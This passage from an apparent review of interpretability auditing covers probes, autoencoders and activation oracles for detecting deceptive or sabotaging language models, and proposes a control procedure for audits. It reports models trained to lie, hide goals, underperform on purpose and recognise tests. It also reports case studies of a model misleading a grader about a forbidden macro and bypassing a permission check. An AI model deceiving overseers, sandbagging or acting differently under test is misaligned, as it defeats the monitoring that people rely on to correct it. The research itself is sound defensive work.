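With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A researcher who trains a probe only on ally trials therefore gets exactly the same probe from either label, and the data can't determine which of the two it measures. With rivals the labels are opposites, so the probe's scores on rival trials satisfy

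$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}}$$

A probe that tracks the prescribed answer perfectly will score 0 as a truth probe, even if the truth is as easy to read as before.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial he evaluated. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on held-out activations across three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still recover the true bit. These probes also had about twice as many training examples (700 against roughly 350), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

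In the table, the true bit is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so a linear probe couldn't fit it from those two features alone. The probe was probably reading a copy of the bit from the system prompt. Jayabahu didn't keep the probe's scores on ally trials, which would have confirmed that one direction ranks the truth correctly for both kinds of user. He also tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit, but no model he tested deceived reliably in that version, so the experiment can't show whether a probe would find a truth that the model had inferred.

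An auditor can't fix the problem by reversing the probe's sign, because the sign was already correct for two other models. Those models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on them.

Retraining a probe for each condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt that told it to deceive rivals. When he trained a new probe on the ally trials of each variant, AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe trained once, on a reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. An auditor who saw only the retrained probes' results might have concluded that some prompts made the model hide the truth.

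### Parts of a probe that the model ignores

Even a probe that measures the right property may rely on features that don't affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to judge factual statements wrongly. They ranked SAE latents by how closely each latent's direction d_i aligns with the probe's weights w, measured by |w · d_i|, and separately by how strongly small changes in each latent affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 latents in the two rankings shared 12 latents, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance.

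They then ablated latents and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13.0% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 26.9%. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6.1%, and removing random ones flipped 1.0%. Removing the probe-only latents changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. Part of a probe's reading can therefore change with little effect on the model's answers.

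Some of the gap comes from how the researchers built the sets. They chose the shared latents partly for their influence on the output and excluded influential latents from the probe-only set. When they chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The alignment score also ignores how active a latent is, and accounting for activity raised the flip rate for 16 of the probe's latents to 17.6%. The study therefore shows that a probe's weights alone don't identify what the model uses. It doesn't show that the probe is unrelated to the model's behaviour, and it isn't evidence that the probe detects poorly.

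### Flexible probes as sabotage alarms

The best case for using flexible probes as detectors is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), a study of sabotage. It assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which end with a statement that contradicts information available to the model from the context. It then trained four kinds of probe on them, from linear ones to a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. A detector needs to work on situations unlike its training data, so the transformer could be useful even though it could compute much of the answer itself and would probably have poor selectivity on a control task.

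The researchers tested the probes on agents that carried out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. After each tool call, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They filled in "Yes" and "No" as the agent's answer and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

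Small gains in AUROC, such as these of 1.0 and 0.4 points, can accompany larger differences at the thresholds that monitors use. At a 1% false alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, one probe's detection rate for steps after sabotage had begun was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor built on the Kimi K3 model. Each detector's threshold was set on the test data, so its false alarm rate in deployment could differ. The probes also needed far less compute to run.

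A probe could achieve all this by recovering the text and judging it. Model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden trait, provide a better test of whether the probe detects anything else. Two organisms gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. A monitor that saw only the denial couldn't do better than chance, but a probe separated the two with an AUROC of 99.5%. Probes also distinguished a single model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have, with an AUROC above 90% for five of eight organisms.

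But training a probe may not have been necessary. The researchers also asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This simple method had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight organisms, compared with 90.8% for the transformer probe.

The probe's performance also depended on context. One organism steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when its system prompt described them as enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials in that context, but only 2% of the same denials when the prompt described a free-tier user. For another organism, which was trained to underperform at mathematics, AUROC rose from 63% to 93% when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that a model may not believe it has the goal while the relevant persona is inactive.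 If so, the probe is working correctly, but an auditor who tests the wrong context will still miss the goal.

### Audits with and without the tool

An audit benchmark can measure what a tool adds by giving it to some auditors and not to others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the study, reward models, which score answers during training, share 52 biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

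According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the study, when agents had no access to the model's training data, those with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, and those without it won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The natural language autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, so it mainly helped them connect those behaviours to a common cause. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. When they could also search the data from later training, they mostly looked there, and the autoencoder raised their win rate.

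It isn't clear how much of this information came from the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the suspect model, so it had the Oxford study in its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training brought out this latent knowledge. That can give an auditor a lead, but it isn't the same as reading the model's reasons from an activation. Running the same verbaliser on activations from the original Haiku would show how often it mentions biased reward models without the suspect model's activations. The choice of layer also mattered, since autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

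The study also includes cases from real audits, which the researchers checked by other means:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and they found English translations of prompts paired with answers in the original language.
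- Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged tool returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence an output, supported this.
- Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade them, then added a variable stating that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's text never mentioned.

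The first two cases show that descriptions can lead to correct hypotheses, but not that anyone needed the descriptions to reach them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked two older Claude models to guess the cause of the behaviour in four of the study's cases from a plain account of it, without seeing any activations. In every case, the published cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the ignored tool result, it was the first guess in all 20 attempts. The people who wrote the accounts knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. An auditor with several plausible guesses still has to find out which one is right.

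*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) makes a broader comparison on Qwen3.6-27B. It introduces an "observer", which is the model itself, trained further to answer questions about its own behaviour. The tests cover sycophancy, lying, reward hacking and similar problems.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The model after general honesty training | 0.864 |
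| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.776 |
| Two other models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The oracle scored 0.032 lower than the transcript reader. The study attributes part of the observer's lead to the weights it shares with the target, because the other models trained on the same data did much worse. But those models also did worse than the transcript reader, which was not trained on that data. They may have been poor at the task, which would make them a weak control.

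### Predicting what a prompt edit will change

Karvonen and colleagues introduce CHIVE, a method that directly tests whether interpretability tools help explain a model's behaviour. An investigating agent looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused most of these mistakes.

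A second agent then reads the original transcript and a proposed edit, and predicts whether the edit will change how often the behaviour occurs. An edit counts as a change if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if it moves by at most 15. Some agents can also query the target model's activations up to five times. The table gives AUROC on 1,294 predictions about Gemma.

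| What the agent could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. For Opus, the losses were between 0.002 and 0.006. Changing the number of queries or token positions didn't help, and neither did an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either.

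The agents did pay attention to the tools. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions contained the same phrase and nothing about decompilers. The agent correctly predicted that Gemma would give the same explanation without the surrounding code. In another case, Gemma chose the Twitch channel "xqc" because the name appeared as a default value elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

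Gains and losses like these cancelled out, partly because the descriptions rarely connect a cause to its effect. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the autoencoder's descriptions for only three. Weaker hints were common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by just 0.001. The descriptions also led Opus to predict more often that an edit would change nothing. This lowered Opus's accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

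This is strong but limited evidence against relying on these tools to explain ordinary behaviour. The agents could read activations but not change them, and nobody knows how well any reader could do without changing them. An activation may also show how a model interprets a sentence without showing what would happen if the sentence were different. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices by fairly small models, and a frontier model may understand such behaviours well from the text. The tools might help more when the reader is no more capable than the model it is studying.

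Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. Neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama-3.1-8B predicted the effects on its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same examples. The oversight study attributes part of its observer's lead to a model's access to its own internals, and this result doesn't support that explanation. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't directly contradict each other.

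### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Activation tools have done better on model organisms than on CHIVE's ordinary behaviour, and the way researchers make organisms may partly explain this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 organisms, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five token positions:

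$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\big]$$

Decoding this average into tokens gave words related to the fine-tuning, such as "culinary" for the baking model, which suggests that fine-tuning affected the model even on unrelated subjects. Adding the average to the activations during an unrelated request made the model write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. An agent with these results did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details.

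The researchers suspect a kind of overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by always leaning towards it. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

A tool can therefore succeed on such an organism by revealing a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues describe auditors looking for such concepts in the readouts of models that hide a secret word. This strategy can't work when the prompt contains the cause of the behaviour, as with the names "max" and "min". It may also have helped in the reward-model audit, since the Oxford study sometimes appeared in the autoencoder's output even on generic prompts.

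*AuditBench* (2026), which covers 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, also found that results depend on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model. Results from models trained on synthetic documents often failed to carry over to models trained on example conversations or with preference training. Tools that worked with the model's inputs and outputs did best overall when the auditing agent had help using them, while tools that read internals gave some additional benefit on some models. Agents also sometimes failed to use relevant evidence that a tool had given them, so a low success rate doesn't always mean the tool failed.

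### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Developers have reason to want readouts of unspoken beliefs because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in deployment, and what it writes doesn't reliably show whether it recognised the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Without prompting, however, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

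Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6 that it was being evaluated. They generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that 26% of responses counted as aware on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

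Rates of measured test awareness fell or stayed level when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. But a verbaliser could produce the same result by recovering the prompt's text from the activations and classifying it as a test. Some descriptions mentioned the format of a particular benchmark, and the only two flagged transcripts from internal coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. Steering is better evidence because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. Adding a vector for "this is a test" raised the measured awareness, and subtracting it lowered it. This shows that the autoencoder can detect awareness that has been added, but not how accurately it detects awareness that arises naturally. On a blackmail test, it measured less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

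To provide the missing labels, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. Telling the model that it wasn't in an evaluation reduced the symbol's frequency to below 1%. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using tools built on the original model.

The best readouts had median AUROCs across four benchmarks of 0.661 for probes, 0.717 for a lens and 0.632 for activation oracles. These figures overstate the tools' performance, because the researchers picked the best readouts using the same benchmarks. The base model without oracle training reached 0.580 with its own best readout, so oracle training added only about 0.05. On one benchmark, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

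The result comes from a single organism, and its symbol mostly tracks exam-like questions rather than suspicious requests. The model may also not have recognised the test by the time the tools read its activations. Even so, a probe that follows a method from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 system card was close to chance here. (A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model.)

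### How system cards use these readouts

According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 report using interpretability tools on questions whose answers can't be checked, such as whether the model is aware of a test without saying so, reasons about a grader or has negative emotions. The cards mostly hedge about how far to trust the results.

In Anthropic's post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these case studies don't include a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, so readers can't tell how much of a conclusion came from the tool. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable, because a readout of a concept such as concealment can be informative in itself, but they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

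One of its examples is a finding that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the check had it viewed doing so as illegitimate. An auditor could investigate this by making the prohibition explicit and rerunning the task, but this change might also make the scenario look more like a test.

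## A test procedure for a readout used in an audit

A correct answer from a trained readout can have several sources, and each control rules out only some of them. An auditor therefore needs a sequence of controls, but researchers haven't agreed on one. Barez and colleagues describe the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem. They propose judging every method on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.

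### Published checklists

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and should state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rated four families of methods, including probes and SAEs, on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and found that none met all three standards.

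Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, come closest to a practical checklist. They pair common pitfalls with checks and give ten steps for auditing activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Their minimum standard is that an explanation fails if it survives randomised labels or weights. In their medical example, auditors examine a study's claim that certain components make a model label patients as urgent. They reproduce the main results, then notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". When they instead measure the gap between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", they find that several components have almost no effect or a negative one, which replication alone would not have shown. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

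Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want every paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what changes if they fail. They checked the main text of ten papers and found no section on such assumptions in any of them. They also report finding none in a sample of 30 papers, but the coders for that sample saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section.

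The steps in the table combine these recommendations with controls from earlier experiments. The first three have to come before any results.

| Step | Explanation it excludes | What it leaves standing | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | None, but it lets later steps refute the claim | Everything | Leavitt and Morcos |
| 2. List everything the tool was given | None, but it shows what to test | Everything on the list | Lin and Liu, for assumptions |
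| 3. Fix thresholds | Someone picked the best of many results | A badly designed test | Lan and colleagues |
| 4. Randomise labels or targets | The tool can fit any labels equally well | Shortcuts in the real labels | Hewitt and Liang |
| 5. Randomise the model's weights | The input and architecture are enough | Unrelated things that the model learned | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
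| 6. Test a clean twin | The tool gives this answer for any similar model | Other differences between the twins | Chen and colleagues, using the original model |
| 7. Add a text-only reader | The visible text is enough | Knowledge that only the tool has | Li and colleagues |
| 8. Match capacity | The tool won because it was larger or had more training | A small tool that computes the answer | Hewitt and Liang |
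| 9. Set cue against state | The tool follows that cue | Cues that nobody thought of | Jayabahu |
| 10. Intervene | The model ignores the state | A wrong account of what the state does | Lan and colleagues |

### Before the first result

The claim "Just before the model answers, its activations carry information about its hidden goal that the transcript doesn't" is specific enough that it could turn out to be false, while "The model has a hidden goal" is too vague to test. The claim needs to specify when the activations are read because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, auditors often read them after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive. The claim also determines which steps are necessary. For example, a readout used as an alarm has to work on new cases, but testing it doesn't require an intervention.

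The list of what the tool was given should include its labels, its training text and any knowledge from pretraining. If the tool started as a copy of the suspect model, the list should also include the suspect's weights. In every case it should include the choice of layer and the wording of the question. Donnelly and colleagues asked their oracle whether a model believed it was in "evaluation or deployment" and then reversed the two words, in case the oracle favoured whichever came later. Hardware can matter too. Chen and colleagues found that rebuilding their map of SAE latents on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as retraining the model with a new seed, so they withdrew a finding about training length.

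Fixing thresholds, which helps only if the test makes the right comparison, means writing down the pass mark, the sample size and the conclusion that will follow from each outcome. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) archived a hash of its criteria before taking measurements, so that nobody could change them unnoticed, and wrote the text for failure in advance. All three of its first tests failed. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reported two outcomes that its researchers had hoped to avoid. Chen and colleagues had registered a causal test of their fine-tuning result. The expected effect reversed in two versions, and the third failed a quality check, so they claim that the activations changed but not that the mechanism did.

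An auditor should also work out how large an effect the test could miss. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adapts the way laboratories check a scale. He compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, then measures models with known amounts of harmful training. When he finds no change, he reports how large a change the test could have missed. A verbaliser needs the same kind of positive control, on a model known to have the trait, because it may fail to report a trait that is present. The oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva found unable to name a hidden word usually gave their wrong answers with confidence.

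### Random labels, random networks and twins

Random labels have to depend on something the tool could memorise, such as the word type in part-of-speech tagging. The equivalent test for a verbaliser is to retrain it on activations paired with the wrong descriptions. If the retrained verbaliser names the hidden goal as often as the original did, the activation isn't providing the answer.

For the next control, the auditor retrains the tool on several networks with random weights. Running an existing verbaliser on random activations isn't enough, because it will probably produce nonsense on inputs so unlike its training data, and the real result will look good by comparison. If B is the number of random networks and T is the tool's score, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

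$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applied this test to probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. Probes on every pretrained layer easily beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of BERT.

BERT may still compute something about sentiment despite this result, because a random network also carries the input, as it did for the part-of-speech probes. The control can also make the tool look better than it is. If many random layers scramble the words, the tool could score higher on a trained network just because that network keeps the words readable.

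A clean twin is a better comparison for a claim about one trait, because it is a working language model. For example, in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of four models to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and used verbalisers trained only on the original models. On text that contained none of the three words, the verbalisers named a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The text was the same for every copy, so text inversion can't explain the difference.

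However, a twin may differ in more than the trait. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of its subject on unrelated text, so a tool may detect that the suspect's training data was about medicine, for example, rather than that it has a hidden goal. A better twin is trained on the same subject and in the same style, but without the goal. The false alarm rate also depends on how common the goal's words are. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B copies that weren't hiding that word. A clean model's rate for an unusual word would be a poor estimate of its rate for "book".

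One twin is also a very small sample. Chen and colleagues found that the distance between two fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed was more than half their distance from the original model. They also proved a limit on what can be concluded from a few runs, and the same reasoning applies to twins. If the suspect is no different from k clean twins, it still has a 1/(k + 1) chance of getting the highest score. That chance is 1/2 with one twin, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 19 twins.

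### A fair competitor

The text-only reader should get the whole transcript, along with the same question, the same number of attempts and equivalent training to the verbaliser, because a weak reader makes the tool look better than it is. If the verbaliser has seen a million training examples and the reader none, the verbaliser's lead may come from the extra training. If the verbaliser began as a copy of the suspect, the reader should too. Otherwise the verbaliser might recognise a clue in the text because of something in the suspect's weights. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that investigators separate what the transcript reveals from what only the tool reveals.

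The other comparisons also need matched capacity, so the tool should have the same size and training in every condition, and the auditor should try several sizes. Trying several sizes is hard with a verbaliser because a small language model may simply write badly. One substitute is to train a linear probe on models with and without the goal. If the probe also detects the goal in models it wasn't trained on, the result doesn't depend on a verbaliser's ability to reason. If it detects nothing, the result is ambiguous, as with any simple probe.

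The auditor then needs cases in which the obvious cue and the claimed state disagree. To test for a hidden goal of promoting one company, the auditor could have a clean model discuss that company at length and the suspect model discuss gardening. A tool that tracks the goal should give a positive reading only for the suspect, while a tool that tracks the topic should give one only for the clean model. A negative reading for the suspect may not mean the tool has failed, because the goal may be inactive during a conversation about gardening, as the sabotage study's cloud-provider example suggests. It therefore helps to include a gardening prompt on which the suspect demonstrably acts on its goal.

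### Interventions and unnatural activations

An intervention tests whether the state affects behaviour. The auditor changes the activation or the prompt, predicts the result and then checks the model's output. An activation edit can push the model into a state that no input would produce. Suppose two coordinates always match in natural activations, so they can only be (0, 0) or (1, 1). Swapping one coordinate between these gives (1, 0), and the model's response may be unrelated to its ordinary processing. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce unnatural activations in most settings. It also finds shifts away from natural activations with mean-difference patching, SAE reconstructions and a learned alignment map.

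Only some unnatural activations are a problem. To find out which ones, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on benchmark prompts. Because the researchers know where those pathways are, they can tell when an intervention produces the right answer through the wrong mechanism. An auditor of an ordinary model lacks this information, but can compare an activation edit with natural variation and with a random edit of the same size. Editing the prompt instead avoids unnatural activations but usually changes more than one thing.

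### An invented audit

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor suspects that a model has a hidden goal. The auditor runs 40 prompts on both that model and a clean twin, with each model writing its own answers, and counts how often each reader names the goal.

| Reader | Suspect | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser | 34 of 40 (85%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Text-only reader | 22 of 40 (55%) | not run |

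On the suspect, the verbaliser leads by 30 percentage points. Treating all the samples as independent, the rough 95% interval is

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{40} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{40}} = 0.30 \pm 0.19$$

or 11 to 49 points. But both readers had the same 40 prompts, and some prompts probably reveal more than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, which removes the variation that the two readers share. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the verbaliser names the goal, and c the number on which only the text-only reader does. The standard error of the gain is then

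$$\frac{1}{40}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{40}}$$

The totals determine b − c, which is 12, but not b or c individually. If the verbaliser named the goal on all 22 prompts where the text-only reader did, then b = 12 and c = 0, and the interval narrows to 16 to 44 points. If their successes overlapped as little as possible, then b = 18 and c = 6, and the interval widens to 8 to 52 points. The auditor has to keep the result for each prompt to calculate b and c. Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, which depends only on b and c, to compare verbalisers with their text-only baseline.

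Both calculations assume that the 40 prompts are independent of one another. If they are instead ten scenarios in four wordings each, and the wording never affects the result, the standard error doubles and the first interval becomes −8 to 68 points, which includes zero. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one real benchmark. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of most questions but counts each question once.

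Now suppose that the auditor gave the suspect a 10% chance of having the goal before seeing any readings. For models that have the goal, assume that the verbaliser names it 85% of the time. That figure should come from models known to have it, not from the suspect, whose status is the question. For clean models, assume the twin's 15%. One positive reading then gives

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90 \times 0.15} \approx 0.39$$

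So the goal is still more likely absent than present. The table doesn't show how many of the twin's 40 transcripts led the text-only reader to name the goal. If that number were one, a single positive reading from the text-only reader would raise the probability to 71%. The text-only reader would find the goal less often than the verbaliser, but each positive reading would be stronger evidence.

Repeating this update for all 40 readings would be a mistake, because they share a suspect, a verbaliser and a question, so one flaw can affect all of them. Each positive reading multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each negative one divides them by the same amount. After 34 positives and 6 negatives, the odds would have grown by a factor of more than 10²¹, and no audit of one model can justify such confidence. If the verbaliser tends to mention this goal for any model with similar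 fine-tuning, it may do so on every prompt. More prompts give a better estimate of how often it names the goal for this suspect, but not of how often it would do so for other clean models. Estimating that second rate requires more twins, and a different kind of tool would also help.

Repeated readings help with random errors. The four oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) were right on 17% to 65% of samples. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best calibrated measure of confidence.

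If the prompts are independent and the readers equally capable, the result supports the claim that the verbaliser obtained information beyond the transcript. Both comparisons could also give this result if the verbaliser was copied from the suspect and got the goal from its own weights, as may have happened in the reward-model audit. Running the suspect's transcripts through the twin and verbalising the twin's activations would test this.

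The result doesn't show that the goal drives the suspect's behaviour. An internal reading can change without a visible change in behaviour, as Kaplan found when he fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Internal readings moved steadily with that share, but until three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. When he switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, its answers shifted steadily too. An auditor with only the internal reading couldn't have predicted which setting would reveal the change. The next step in testing the hidden goal would be to remove the model's opportunity to pursue it, or edit the activation, and see whether the model's choices change.

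### Changes for probes, dictionaries and fitted ablations

The order stays much the same for other tools, but the controls take different forms.

| Step | Probe | Sparse dictionary | Fitted ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels or targets | Random labels by word or position | Random labels when choosing latents | Random answers as the target |
| Random weights | Retrain on random networks | Retrain on random networks, and try random directions | Repeat the search on a random network |
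| Clean twin | Apply the same probe to both models | Apply the same dictionary to both models | Apply the same constants or mask to both models |
| Text-only baseline | A classifier trained on the words | A classifier trained on the words | An empty circuit that gives the usual answer |
| Capacity | Vary probe size and training data | Choose from equally many latents | Fit equally many constants or mask entries |
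| Cue against state | Wording and label disagree | The word appears without the concept | Two possible rules give different answers |
| Intervention | Change the direction the probe reads | Ablate the latent and a random one | Try other replacement values |

For a probe, the tests with random labels and the text-only classifier take little enough compute to run first. Randomly rotating the activations, one null that the Dead Salmons paper suggests, won't help with a linear probe retrained on the rotated activations, because training can rotate the probe's weights to match and produce the same score. The rotation is more useful for a fixed tool such as the logit lens, which isn't retrained.

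Before anyone relies on a single latent from a dictionary, they need to retrain the dictionary with other seeds and check whether the latent returns. The frozen dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues are meant as a reusable check on this kind of tool. A claim that fine-tuning changed something needs the original model as a control. In Chen and colleagues' data, a model trained with reinforcement learning seemed to concentrate its connections on a few latents. Reinforcement learning hadn't caused the concentration, because the top 1% of latents in the original model already received 42.7% of the total connection weight.

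A fitted ablation already intervenes on the model, so the main question is whether its conclusion depends on the fit. The ablation also needs a test for backup routes. The Dead Salmons paper gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy a one-bit input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting either component to zero leaves the output unchanged, so the other looks like the whole circuit. The experimenter can test these two accounts by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which a circuit containing only B can't explain. Doing the same with B rules out a circuit containing only A. An auditor who has only set components to zero can accurately report that either component is sufficient, but not that one of them is the whole circuit.
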